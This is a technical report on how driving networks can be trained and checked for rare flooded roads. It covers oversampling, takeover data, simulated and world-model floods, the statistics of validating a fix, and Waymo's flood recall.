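L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

Suppose that 1 clip in 1,000,000 shows a flood, that its loss is 10, and that the loss on ordinary clips averages 0.1. The flood then adds 0.00001 to the average loss. Reducing the loss on ordinary clips by 0.01% would lower the average as much as eliminating the flood's loss completely. The network also trains on small batches of clips. If each batch has 1,000 clips, about 1 batch in 1,000 contains a flood, and the next 999 may undo what the network learned from it.

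A weighted loss gives some clips more influence:

L_w = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w_Nℓ_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

Oversampling has the same average effect as giving rare clips a larger weight, but training shows the network those clips more often instead. This avoids the occasional enormous adjustment that a weight of 10,000 would cause. The table shows the effect of oversampling when training draws 10 million clips from a collection of 10 million that includes ten floods.

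| Floods as a share of clips drawn | Equivalent weight | Times each flood clip appears | Times each ordinary clip appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001% (random) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 1% | About 10,100 | 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 250,000 | 200,000 | 0.8 |

### The costs of oversampling

Oversampling shows the network the same floods more often but adds no new ones. If the ten clips come from three underpasses, a network that sees each clip 10,000 times can learn to recognise those underpasses by their graffiti or guard rails. The water detector that Malone and colleagues trained at one puddled site did far worse at four others, even without extreme oversampling. Clips of ten floods in different places would be much more useful than the same number from a single flood.

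It also makes the network overestimate how common floods are. If floods make up a share f of real cases and a share p of the training mix, a network that fits its training data well multiplies the true odds of a flood by:

k = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [f / (1 − f)]

In the earlier example of an ordinary wet day, 1 wet patch in 1,000 was untraversable. If untraversable patches make up 20% of the training examples, the training mix inflates the odds by a factor k of about 250. An alarm that is right 4.5% of the time then has an estimated probability of 92%. A patch with a true chance of 1 in 10,000 gets an estimate of 2.4%, so a car with a stopping threshold of 1% would stop for it. Engineers can correct the estimate by dividing the odds by k before the planner uses it. An end-to-end network may have no estimate to correct, so the bias can directly affect its braking. Adding puddles, shadows and shiny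 dry asphalt to the training mix helps with either design.

The third drawback is that ordinary driving can get worse. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, find that oversampling and reweighting often improve performance on rare cases but worsen it on frequent ones. Their model instead sends different kinds of scene to different specialised sub-networks when predicting how other road users will move.

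Gao and colleagues varied how much of the training mix came from takeovers. Their model did best with 20%, which raised its driving score, a measure of routes completed and rules obeyed, from 84.79 to 87.25. Larger shares did less well, and training on takeovers alone gave the worst result. At 20%, each takeover sample appeared in training about 15 times as often as an ordinary one. The best share for floods could be quite different, since the takeover samples came from ordinary traffic and there were about 50,000 of them.

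Retraining can also erase what a network has already learned. Mao and colleagues studied vision-language models, which learn from general pictures and text before they are trained to drive. One recognised kerbs and rocks, but the driving model built from it missed them. Retraining only a small part of the network reduced the forgetting but made the model worse at its driving tasks. A model trained on thousands of news photographs of floods might similarly lose some of that knowledge after training on millions of dry roads, though Mao and colleagues did not test floods separately.

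### The curse of rarity

Engineers call the wider problem the "curse of rarity". The argument is that the most important events for safety are so rare that random driving data contains almost no information about them, however much of it there is. With N random clips and a flood rate of f, the expected number of floods is f × N, and the relative error in anything estimated from them is roughly:

1 / √(f × N)

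If one clip in a million shows a flood, estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% takes 100 floods, and therefore 100 million clips. Five yes-or-no conditions (night, falling rain, mud, a visible current, traffic ahead) divide those floods into 32 combinations, with an average of about three floods each. Failures also become harder to collect as the system improves, because a car that fails a tenth as often has to drive ten times as far to produce the same number.

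The argument is strongest against simply driving more miles and weaker against targeted search. People kept about 30% of what Waymo's search selected but only 0.03% of the original miles, so the selected footage was roughly 900 times richer in rare scenes. A network may also learn about floods from photographs taken by other people. But a search can't find a flood that the fleet never recorded. Weather restrictions and service pauses protect the cars now, but they also make flood recordings rarer, which slows the collection of data for a better fix. An operator can partly avoid this by sending out cars with trained drivers while passenger service is paused.

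### Why good driving is not enough

The simplest way to train a driving network is to have it copy good human drivers, but it then does not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. Careful drivers turn back before a flood, so their recordings do not show a car with its front wheels already in the water or how to reverse out. If the network misjudges the water's edge by two metres, it enters a situation that is missing from its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

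Small errors can therefore add up quickly. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in familiar situations. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the car in an unfamiliar situation and every later decision is wrong too. The expected number of mistakes over 100 decisions, or ten seconds, is then about 4.9, compared with 0.1 if the network could recover immediately. For an error rate ε and T decisions, the expected number grows roughly as εT²/2 in the worst case and is εT with immediate recovery.

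Dataset aggregation (DAgger), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, adds the missing situations:

1. Train a network on recordings of an expert.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add these answers to the original recordings, without discarding anything.
5. Retrain on the whole collection and repeat from step 2.

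For a flooded road, the second round would include views from the water's edge labelled "stop" or "reverse". Keeping the old recordings prevents the network from losing its ability to drive on a dry road.

The original DAgger is hard to use with real cars. Someone would have to let a flawed network drive towards the water, and an expert who labels steering angles from a recording can't feel how the car responds. In HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant, a person supervises the car and takes over when necessary. The takeover marks a likely error, and the person's driving afterwards shows a better action in the situation the network created. If the driver stops at the water's edge and reverses, the recording shows a recovery that is missing from the careful drivers' data.

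### Systems that learn from takeovers

*TakeAD* (2025) trains a driving network on expert takeovers. It first uses a DAgger stage to teach the network to copy the expert's interventions, then uses preference training to make it favour the expert's behaviour over the alternatives.

Gao and colleagues also train on the last second of driving before each takeover. Nobody has corrected the driving yet, so their software supplies a written instruction based on what is about to go wrong, such as "stop now to avoid a collision". After three rounds of takeovers and retraining, the share of simulated routes that the model completed in time without violations rose from 64.84% to 73.73%.

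The gains shrank with each round. Gao and colleagues suspect this is because their expert, a rule-based program, has access to everything in the simulation, while the network gets only a front camera image. The same problem would be serious for floods. An expert given the exact depth would cross 10 cm of brown water and stop at 50 cm. If both depths look the same in the camera image, the network can't learn to distinguish them and may learn an average response, such as slowing down. It would be better if the expert acted only on what the car can detect.

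Ren and colleagues use takeovers by real drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. After removing faulty logs, they had 11,162 takeovers. Copying what happened in each log would teach the network to respond as late as the driver did, so they construct earlier responses. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, the shifted path is:

p′(s) = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

The shifted path starts the driver's correction Δ seconds sooner, with Δ between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. Suppose a car at 40 mph is 25 m from a flood when its driver brakes at 5 m/s². It enters the water at about 19 mph. If the same braking starts half a second earlier, the car stops about 2 m short of the water. The shifted path is useful for training only if the sensors could already detect the water when the earlier correction starts.

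Earlier is not always better, and some shifted paths left the road on a sharp bend. The team therefore trained a second network to score about 130 candidate paths per scene, including the deployed model's own plans and random variations of them. In the six seconds before a takeover, a penalty teaches this scorer to rank the recorded path below the alternatives:

penalty = log(1 + e^(score of recorded path − average score of the others))

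This average gives high scores extra influence. The penalty is 2.13 if the recorded path scores 2 points higher than the others, and 0.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The recorded path stays in the training data unless another candidate scores clearly higher. In the final system, this rule replaced about a third of the recorded paths from those six seconds. When the team loosened the conditions and replaced 78%, the results got slightly worse.

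The table shows the share of 587 reconstructed real scenes that each version drove without failing the automated checks, mostly for collisions.

| Scene | Deployed model | Copying the takeovers | Ren and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another car cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
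| Junction | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All scenes | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Copying the takeovers improved results overall but made them slightly worse in two of the five kinds of scene. The full method improved results in all five. Other traffic in these tests followed its recorded path and did not react to the car. None of the five kinds of scene involves water.

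Ren and colleagues retrained only the parts of the network that propose and choose paths. An update like this might correct a car that detects a flood and drives in anyway, but it could not enable the car to detect water that its sensing layers miss.

### Biases in takeover data

Drivers take over for many reasons besides danger. In Ren and colleagues' raw logs, 35.8% of takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, and 33.5% concerned lane changes. Some drivers take over because the car is slow or uncomfortable, even if its plan is safe. If a car correctly stops for deep water and an impatient driver takes over and drives through, the recording makes driving through appear to be the correct action.

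A drive without a takeover is also weak evidence that the car drove well, because drivers can look straight at a hazard and still wait for the car to react. *CoReVLA* (2025) records where drivers are looking when they take over. This could help separate an early response to visible water from a late reaction to the first splash, but it can't identify mistakes that no driver corrected.

The hardest bias to remove arises because drivers who avoid a flood leave no record of its depth. Suppose drivers meet 1,000 flooded roads, of which 300 are untraversable. They enter 10 of the untraversable floods and 500 of the harmless ones. Only 2% of the floods they enter are untraversable, compared with 30% of all the floods. A network trained only on completed crossings would greatly underestimate the danger of water. Labelling every avoided flood as untraversable would mislabel the 200 harmless ones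 that drivers avoided. Malone and colleagues faced a version of this problem with FRED, because they could drive only as close to the floods as was safe.

Engineers can fill in some of the missing water depths later by matching the recorded waterline to a map of the dry road, reading a nearby flood gauge or sending someone to measure the road. They can also generate scenes with a known depth. These would show what the car would have seen had it taken a different path, which *HelloWorld* (2026), a paper on a model for creating driving video, identifies as missing from logs.

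Robotaxi recordings also lack examples of a human avoiding the hazard, because nobody is in the driver's seat. A remote worker or roadside crew usually gets involved only after the car has stopped, so the recording shows how to recover from the situation. Demonstrations of early braking have to come from test drives with a person at the wheel or from another company's supervised cars.

### What Waymo has disclosed about flood data

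Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a family of models called the Critic, which searches driving logs for interesting or problematic scenes and rates the quality of the driving. Larger "Teacher" versions produce the signals that train smaller "Student" versions, and the Students search the logs. Such a system could find many more floods than people could, if the Critic can detect bad decisions about water.

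In October 2025, Waymo reported tens of thousands of miles of driving in snowy places such as Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, along with closed-course tests of losing grip on ice. It described software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road. In the same account, Waymo mentioned rain, fog and sandstorms but not floods.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless included flooded roads among the search criteria they described in their paper that same month, six months before the San Antonio incident. This shows that the company's engineers could search the logs for floods and considered them worth finding, but not how many they found or whether any were used to train the deployed software.

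After the incident, Waymo promised "additional software safeguards", according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (2026). By September it had updated its software to detect floodwater better, which may well have involved new training data. None of these accounts reports how many flood scenes or places Waymo used, how it labelled depth, or how often the cars made the right decision before and after the update. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the cars learned to handle floods in general or only the ones in the training data.

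In August 2026, Waymo (2026) acknowledged that it is impossible to find every edge case on the road, and said it uses simulation to discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars meet them.

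## Generating floods and other rare scenes for training

Simulation can supply flood scenes that driving logs lack, such as the view from halfway through deep water, which no developer can safely record thousands of times with test cars.

A developer can generate the same scene with 10 cm of water and then with 50 cm, keeping the street, light and traffic the same. A network trained on both versions can't tell them apart by the surroundings, so it has to use the water. This helps only if the generated water looks and behaves like real water of that depth.

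### Three ways to make a flood

The simplest method is to edit real footage with an image generator that repaints the lower part of a dry street as water. *An Architecture for the detection of GAN-generated Flood Images with Localization Capabilities* (2022) used the generator ClimateGAN to turn frames from two public driving datasets into 3,900 pictures of flooded streets, in order to train software that recognises fake flood photographs. The streets and cars are real, so the water is the main thing that can look wrong. But any lidar scan recorded alongside a picture still shows a dry road, and ClimateGAN has no setting for how much water it adds.

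A physics-based simulator builds the whole street from 3D models, as a video game does. Fuad and Qian used the game engine Unreal Engine 5 to make more than 2.8 million street scenes with seven types of vehicle, in sunshine, afternoon light, rain and darkness. The software sets the water level, so every depth label is exact. However, a simulator contains only what its builders put in. If they add only a flat sheet of water at the right height, the depth is correct, but the water has no current and the road underneath has no holes.

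The simulators that Xiaomi's car team used to collect training data for *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) were similarly limited. They produced physically consistent collisions and cars leaving the road, but only in a narrow range of traffic situations. The team added videos from a generative model, starting from 10,000 real front-camera clips. It checked the written prompts for errors such as impossible braking distances, and people discarded poor videos.

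The third method uses a world model, a network that learns from recordings how a scene changes and how the car's actions affect it. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early control system with an extra module that predicted the system's next inputs from past inputs and actions. Developers using a world model don't have to build the street or write down the physics, but they can't look up the exact depth of the water.

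| Method | Water depth | Lidar | Can the car take a different path? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing footage | Known only if software first measures the scene | Any recorded scan still shows the dry road | No |
| Physics-based simulator | Exact | Calculated from the 3D models | Yes |
| World model | Unknown unless another tool supplies it | Generated with the video, in some models | Yes |

Developers can combine the methods. *Using Simulated Data to Generate Images of Climate Change* (2020) describes a street built in the Unity game engine to help train a flood-image generator, partly because real photographs rarely show the same place both before and after flooding. Malone and colleagues have since recorded such pairs for FRED at four Australian sites. A developer could add artificial flooding to the dry images and compare the results with the images of real floods.

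### How a driving world model produces video

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, describe a recent design that generates video for several cameras at once, together with lidar. The developer specifies:

- the weather and time of day, in words
- the position and optics of each camera
- the path that the car takes
- a map of the road from above
- a 3D box, a category, a picture and a short description for each other road user

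The path, the map and the boxes can change from frame to frame. The model then works in short stretches of video:

1. A separate network compresses the frames so far into a much smaller grid of numbers.
2. The software fills the grid for the next few frames with random noise.
3. The main network turns the noise into a compressed scene, guided by the developer's inputs and the earlier frames.
4. The new frames join the earlier ones, and the process repeats.
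5. The first network expands the result into full pictures.

To learn the third step, the network trains on mixtures of noise and real video:

x(t) = (1 − t) × noise + t × video

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean video). The network learns to estimate the direction from noise to video, which is video − noise. If a number in the grid starts at 0.2 and its clean value is 1.0, the direction is +0.8, and four equal steps of +0.2 reach the clean value. M4World's fast version uses four steps.

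Each new stretch of video builds on frames that the model generated itself, so small errors can accumulate. Zidan and colleagues list this among the field's persistent problems. Cheng and colleagues reduce it by training the network on its own output, and their videos stay stable for 60 seconds. Even slow drift would matter in a flood scene, because the water gets deeper as the waterline rises up the kerb.

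### Labels and lidar for generated scenes

Most labels need no extra work, because the developer has already specified them. If the inputs place a truck in a certain 3D box, that box is also the truck's label. The label is wrong if the model leaves the truck out or draws something else. Cheng and colleagues used a vision-language model to check the requested boxes. It detected an object of the right category in 90.6% of the pictures, compared with 95.4% for real video, and a match to the object's reference picture in 62.7%, compared with 87.0%.

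A bounding box can't represent floodwater, and none of M4World's other basic inputs sets a water level or a current. A developer could therefore request a flood only in words, and the video would have no label for water depth. One variant of the model starts from an edited first frame, and Cheng and colleagues used it to replace a bus with a cement mixer. A developer could perhaps paint water into that frame up to a known level and have the model generate the rest of the video.

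M4World treats a lidar scan as another picture, with 128 × 1,300 pixels that each hold the distance to the nearest surface along one beam, up to 100 m. The usual technique for making a model follow its inputs more closely also makes pictures too vivid, which in a lidar picture shifts the distances. Cheng and colleagues therefore use a different technique for lidar.

*HelloWorld* describes another approach, which generates the lidar scan from seven camera views. It makes separate estimates of whether each beam returns and how far it travelled, which is useful for water because many beams that hit it never return.

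### M4World's test with tree-hauling trucks

Cheng and colleagues tested whether generated scenes can fix detectors' failure to spot trucks loaded with large trees. Detectors miss these trucks from behind because the branches hide almost the whole vehicle. The team had found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

They first adapted the world model to those few clips. They kept the main model fixed and trained a small set of added weights for a few hundred steps. Half of the training examples showed the truck and half showed ordinary driving. This applies to the simulator the same oversampling that engineers use on driving networks.

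The adapted model then generated 500 10-second clips of tree-hauling trucks. The team mixed them with 50,000 real clips, trained a detector on the mixture and tested it on 99 labelled boxes around tree-hauling trucks.

| Training data | Tree-hauling trucks found (recall) | Ordinary detection (mAP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real clips and 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

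Mean average precision (mAP) summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. With about 1% more clips, the detector found 69 of the 99 boxes instead of 1, and got no worse at ordinary objects. Generating the clips also takes fairly little computing time. At medium resolution, the fast version produces 2.3 frames a second for six cameras and a lidar on eight data-centre processors, so 500 clips at ten frames a second would take about six hours.

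The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the test is narrow. With so few real clips, the 99 boxes probably show a few trucks in successive frames, and some may be the trucks that Cheng and colleagues used to adapt the simulator. The table also doesn't include a detector trained on the real clips more often, so it can't show how much of the gain required a world model. Recall doesn't count false alarms, such as a roadside tree labelled as a truck. The test also measured only detection, so it would not reveal a planner that drives on after a correct detection, as may have happened in San Antonio.

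### The Waymo World Model

Waymo (2026) announced its own world model in February 2026, about two months before the San Antonio incident. The company adapted it from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to generate lidar data as well as camera images for Waymo's sensors. Because of the original video training, the model can generate events that Waymo's fleet has never recorded.

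Engineers can control a scene by changing how the car drives, by rearranging the road, traffic lights and other road users, or by describing a change in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume, and a suburban cul-de-sac "completely submerged in stagnant flood water with floating furniture".

So Waymo could generate at least one flooded street before its car drove into one. But a street full of floating furniture is much easier to recognise as dangerous than a patch of brown water on a 40 mph road, and stagnant water has no current. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the abstract of a conference talk by the model's developers, describes Genie 3 as modelling physical properties such as water and lighting, but the water in a generated scene may not have a measurable, correct depth.

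The model can also convert ordinary dashcam or phone video into a simulation of what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded. This may be its most useful feature for floods, because the water in the video is real and people film floods often. Fuad and Qian collected 676 flood frames from TikTok videos of Detroit alone. However, the model would still have to generate the lidar scan, and the depth of the water would remain unknown.

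Waymo's post reports no measured driving benefit. It does not compare the cars' driving before and after they trained or practised on generated scenes, or test whether the generated floods match real ones.

### Survivorship bias

Driving world models learn mostly from drives that ended safely. Even when a driving log contains a dangerous moment, the driver nearly always escapes, so the model learns that dangerous moments end well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this survivorship bias.

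To correct this, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison trained what they call a neutral world model on a mixture of:

- 6,194 crash clips from dashcam videos of accidents
- 1,745 uneventful clips from the same accident collection
- 7,700 clips of routine city driving from the public dataset nuScenes

Most driving is straight ahead, so the researchers repeated clips of turns five times, which brought the share of crash clips to 41%. They also gave extra weight in training to the parts of the picture that show other road users, because these areas are small but determine whether there is a crash.

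The main test used 100 real accident scenes that the model had not trained on, all of which ended in a collision. Each model received one frame and the car's recorded path, starting about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before the impact, and had to generate the rest of the video without being told how other road users would move. People who didn't know which model had made a video judged whether it showed a collision.

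| | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions generated, starting 0.5 s before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions, 50 safe clips from the accident collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| False collisions, 100 routine nuScenes clips | At most 1% | At most 1% | At most 1% |

Vista and GEM, two earlier driving world models, generated few collisions from any of the four starting points, though both did slightly better when the starting point was closer to the impact. In one scene generated by Vista, a crossing van vanished, and in another generated by GEM, the car in front accelerated away. Most often, the car did not follow the path it was supposed to, for example because it stopped in time.

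The safe clips from the accident collection show that the neutral model had not simply learned to add a crash to any dashcam video. But the three models differ in more than their training data, so training on crash clips may not explain the whole gap. As with flood alarms, even a low rate of false collisions matters because crashes are rare. If 1 situation in 1,000 is heading for a crash, a false-collision rate of 1% produces about 12 false collisions for every true one.

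The researchers then used the generated videos to choose between driving paths. They selected 200 scenes in which two driving programs proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. A world model generated a video for each path, and a formula scored the videos for collisions, clearance, progress and comfort. Choosing paths with Vista's videos gave a driving score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the neutral model's videos. Always choosing the successful path would have given 0.959, so the neutral model closed about 45% of the gap between Vista's score and a perfect chooser's.

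A small test with a real van and a pedestrian dummy gave a similar result. Once the dummy started to cross, the neutral model favoured braking at all 30 decision points and Vista at 9. Before the dummy moved, the neutral model wrongly favoured braking at 3 of 30 points and Vista at none. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one short video, so for now it is too slow to drive a car, though it can help train or test one.

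### What generated water can get wrong

None of these collision tests involved water, so applying their results to floods is an inference. Driving logs from floods probably have a similar bias towards completed crossings, so a world model trained on them might show the car successfully crossing almost any flood. Crash videos would not correct this, since a car that stalls or floats may not hit anything. The model would need footage from cars that failed to get across.

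Generated floodwater can look realistic but be at the wrong depth. In *Physics-aware Masked Diffusion-based Flood Simulation for Urban Fisheye Disaster Detection*, Odonchimed, Enkhbayar and colleagues (2026) used image generators to add water to street scenes from fixed traffic cameras, at requested depths between 0.2 and 4 m. The two strongest generators made realistic pictures, but the water was often noticeably higher or lower than requested.

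One method calculates where the water should be before generating it. Software estimates each pixel's 3D position and its height above the nearby ground, then marks every pixel lower than the requested water depth. The generator paints water only in the marked area. Three raters judged 480 images, and by their ratings the pictures then matched the requested depths better, but the match was not measured.

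The raters also agreed least about physical plausibility in the shallower scenes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.14 at a depth of 0.2 m and 0.10 at 0.5 m, compared with 0.46 at 4 m. People checking generated floods by eye will therefore probably miss many errors at shallow depths, which is the range where a car needs to judge the water correctly.

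The calculation floods all the ground in view to the same depth, even on a slope, whereas still water is level and has an edge. This is a flaw for training driving software, which has to learn to recognize a flooded underpass from that edge as the car approaches. A developer with a map of the road could check the generated waterline against one calculated from the map.

Odonchimed and colleagues tested still pictures. Video, lidar and the car's own motion add further ways to be wrong, and here the evidence is indirect:

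- **Current.** A model with no input for the current can generate ripples that suggest any flow speed.
- **Lidar.** A model trained mostly on dry roads may fill a flooded lane with ordinary returns. A detector trained on those scans would learn to ignore missing points as a sign of water.
- **Effect on the car.** In M4World and the neutral world model, the car's path is an input. If a developer requests a straight path through a metre of water, the model has no reason to make the car float.

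The last error could be the most harmful for a planner that learns by trial and error. In such a simulator, driving through the flood would always succeed and would be the quickest way to the destination. *HelloWorld* makes a related distinction between generating what a car would see and a validated simulation, which also needs realistic vehicle motion and traffic that reacts. For floods, a developer could separately calculate when the car starts to slide or float and give the world model that drifting path instead.

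### Synthetic floods tested on real ones

A better way to test generated water is to train a network on it and see whether the network can recognise real floods. For *MultiFloodSynth*, Kang, Jung and colleagues (2025) made 70,117 simulator images, about four-fifths of them flooded. They randomly varied the light, camera position and objects so that a network would not rely on any one setting. The detectors had to find each vehicle and assign it one of five levels according to how much of it was under water. The real training data came from a collection of 2,000 photographs.

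The table gives the mAP for a small and a large detector, apparently tested on real photographs. A detection counts as correct if its box has an IoU of at least 50% with the true box.

| Training data | Small detector | Large detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator images only | 7.41% | 6.94% |
| Real photographs only | 33.21% | 56.66% |
| Both | 35.78% | 58.61% |

The simulator images were nearly useless alone, but adding them to the real images improved detection results by 2 to 3 percentage points. Both detectors found a slightly smaller share of the vehicles after training on the mixture, so the gain came from fewer false detections. That matters less than reducing misses for a car that must not miss a flood. The simulator images scored 93% as high as the real photographs on a measure of realism, so looking realistic clearly wasn't enough to make them good training data.

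Fuad and Qian compared their simulated floods with real photographs more closely. Their first scenes were too dark and too colourful. Their second set was closer to the photographs in brightness and colour but further from them in contrast, which they consider more informative about depth than the other two. After further training on real photographs, their model still sorted real photographs well into three broad depth classes.

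In *A Deep Learning Method for Floodwater Depth Prediction on Roadways*, Sazara, Salahshour and colleagues (2022) trained a depth estimator on both web photographs and simulated streets, then tuned and tested it only on real photographs. That is the right design, but the final test had just 45 images, too few to cover many combinations of darkness, rain and muddy water.

The gain for tree-hauling trucks was far larger than the gain Kang and colleagues found for floods. One likely reason is that the truck detector began with almost no relevant examples, while the flood detectors already had hundreds of real photographs. A robotaxi developer with very few flood recordings might therefore gain more from generated scenes than Kang and colleagues did. But 500 generated clips would probably cover much less of the variation in floods, because water changes its appearance with the sky, the distance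 and the street around it, while a loaded truck keeps roughly the same shape.

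## Checking whether a fix prevents the failure from recurring

After retraining a driving system on recorded or generated floods, engineers need evidence that the car will stop at the next flood, which won't look quite like any in the training data. They also need to know that retraining hasn't made the car worse at something else.

### Testing before and after release

For a car that detects water and drives in, the tests would go roughly like this:

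1. Engineers run the new software on the sensor log from the original failure. They run the old software too, because a test that the old version passes doesn't reproduce the failure.
2. They alter the scene in simulation. Five water depths, four speeds, three kinds of light and four gaps to the car behind make 240 versions of one flood.
3. They drive a real car towards water of known depth on a closed course, with a person ready to brake.
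4. They run regression tests, which check that the new software still handles ordinary driving at least as well as the old.
5. They send the update to a small part of the fleet, then to the rest in stages.
6. They monitor the cars for the old failure and for new ones.

Replaying the recorded log is the most faithful test of the original event, but only until the new software acts differently from the old. If it brakes two seconds earlier, the rest of the log was recorded from positions the car would not have reached, so a simulator has to generate the scene from that point on.

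Engineers should keep some of the altered scenes, and preferably whole locations, out of the training data. The water detector trained at one FRED site did far worse at the other four, which a test at the training site would not have revealed.

Engineers can test real sensors on real water on a closed course, where they can also muddy the water, darken the scene and repeat the approach. They can't easily reproduce a strong current or a queue of impatient traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions closed-course trials and phased public-road testing among the steps Waymo takes before it expands.

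According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the August 2025 release that introduced the school bus defect reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Regression tests with enough stopped school buses might have caught the defect before release.

A staged rollout is good at catching common problems but nearly useless for floods, because few of the cars are likely to meet one. If 5% of Waymo's 3,791 recalled cars ran new software for a week, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting an impassable flood during that week, the expected number of encounters would be 0.19.

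Monitoring is also biased toward detecting needless stops. If a thousand cars each pass ten harmless wet patches on a rainy day, they provide 10,000 tests for needless stops, while tests for driving into floodwater may take years to accumulate. Engineers who respond to the errors reported most often will therefore tend to make the cars less cautious around water.

### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns vehicles that behave dangerously although no part has broken. The standard attributes such behaviour to a design weakness, called a functional insufficiency, and a triggering condition, the specific feature of a situation that exposes the weakness. In San Antonio, the triggering condition was potentially impassable water on a higher-speed road, and the weakness was the software's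 tendency to slow down without stopping.

The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A successful fix moves a situation from "known and hazardous" to "known and not hazardous". It does nothing for hazardous situations that nobody has found yet, so the standard also requires developers to search for those. The developer sets the acceptable failure rate and must then show that the car meets it.

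### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose that a car fails at a share p of floods, and that each flood is an independent test. The chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To show that the car fails at fewer than 1 flood in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 clean encounters. Each failure along the way raises the number:

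| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Encounters needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

A car has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails at 1 flood in 3,000, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 floods without a failure.

In principle, the count also restarts when the software changes, because the earlier encounters tested a different version. Engineers can keep some of the old evidence if the new version makes the same decisions when they replay those encounters.

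Far fewer encounters are enough to show that a fix has improved the software. If the old software drove into half of the floods it met on fast roads, it would have a 1.6% chance of stopping at six in a row. Six stops in a row by the new software would therefore be good evidence that it is better, though they would also be compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

### Many cars in one storm

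A fleet's encounters with flooded roads in the same storm are not independent tests of a fix, because the cars run the same software and often face the same water in the same light and weather.

A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much evidence is left. With m encounters per storm and a correlation ρ between outcomes in the same storm (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always identical), the effective number of encounters is:

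n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The table applies this to 3,000 clean encounters from 30 storms, with 100 in each.

| Correlation within a storm | Effective encounters | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 98 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 30 | About 10% |

Even a weak correlation makes the bound ten times worse. An operator learns more from a few cars in many storms, in different cities and at different times of day, than from a large fleet in a single storm.

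### What simulated encounters add

A simulator can run a million floods overnight, and if the car handles them all correctly, then by the formula its failure rate in simulated floods is below 3 in a million. But if 1 real flood in 200 has something the simulator lacks, such as a fast current, and the car fails at half of those, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 400, however many simulated floods it handles correctly.

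Fixing failures can also make a simulator less informative. Engineers fix the failures it reproduces, so a growing share of the remaining failures are ones it cannot reproduce.

To check a simulator, engineers can recreate floods that the cars encountered and compare the software's decisions in simulation with those it made on the road. If the decisions match in all of 60 independent floods, the same bound applies, and the simulator could still be wrong about up to 5% of floods, which is far too many to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. Simulation is most useful for finding failures, because a single simulated failure is convincing evidence if it also occurs on a closed course.

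### The flood recall

Waymo's May 2026 report to NHTSA on recall 26E026 did not include a final remedy, and searches of the agency's public files up to early December did not find the amended report the agency required. Those files can be months out of date, so Waymo may have filed it.

In its reply to the May report, NHTSA also reminded Waymo that recalls require eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. These reports count the vehicles that have received a remedy, and all 3,791 had the interim restrictions on the first day, but the counts would not show how the cars behave at a flooded road.

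Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio again in September, as Karlis (2026), in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*, reported on the 17th. CultureMap San Antonio (2026) lists three changes:

- weather alerts that react faster to heavy rain
- software that is better at detecting floodwater
- software that is better at adjusting the car's route

The cars had also been driving themselves around the city for a few weeks without customers. (The same article says that Waymo withdrew all 3,791 cars after the Atlanta flood and returned them over the summer, starting with less flood-prone places such as Phoenix. Nothing in the recall filing supports this, and the article may be mixing up the flood pauses with the freeway pause described below.)

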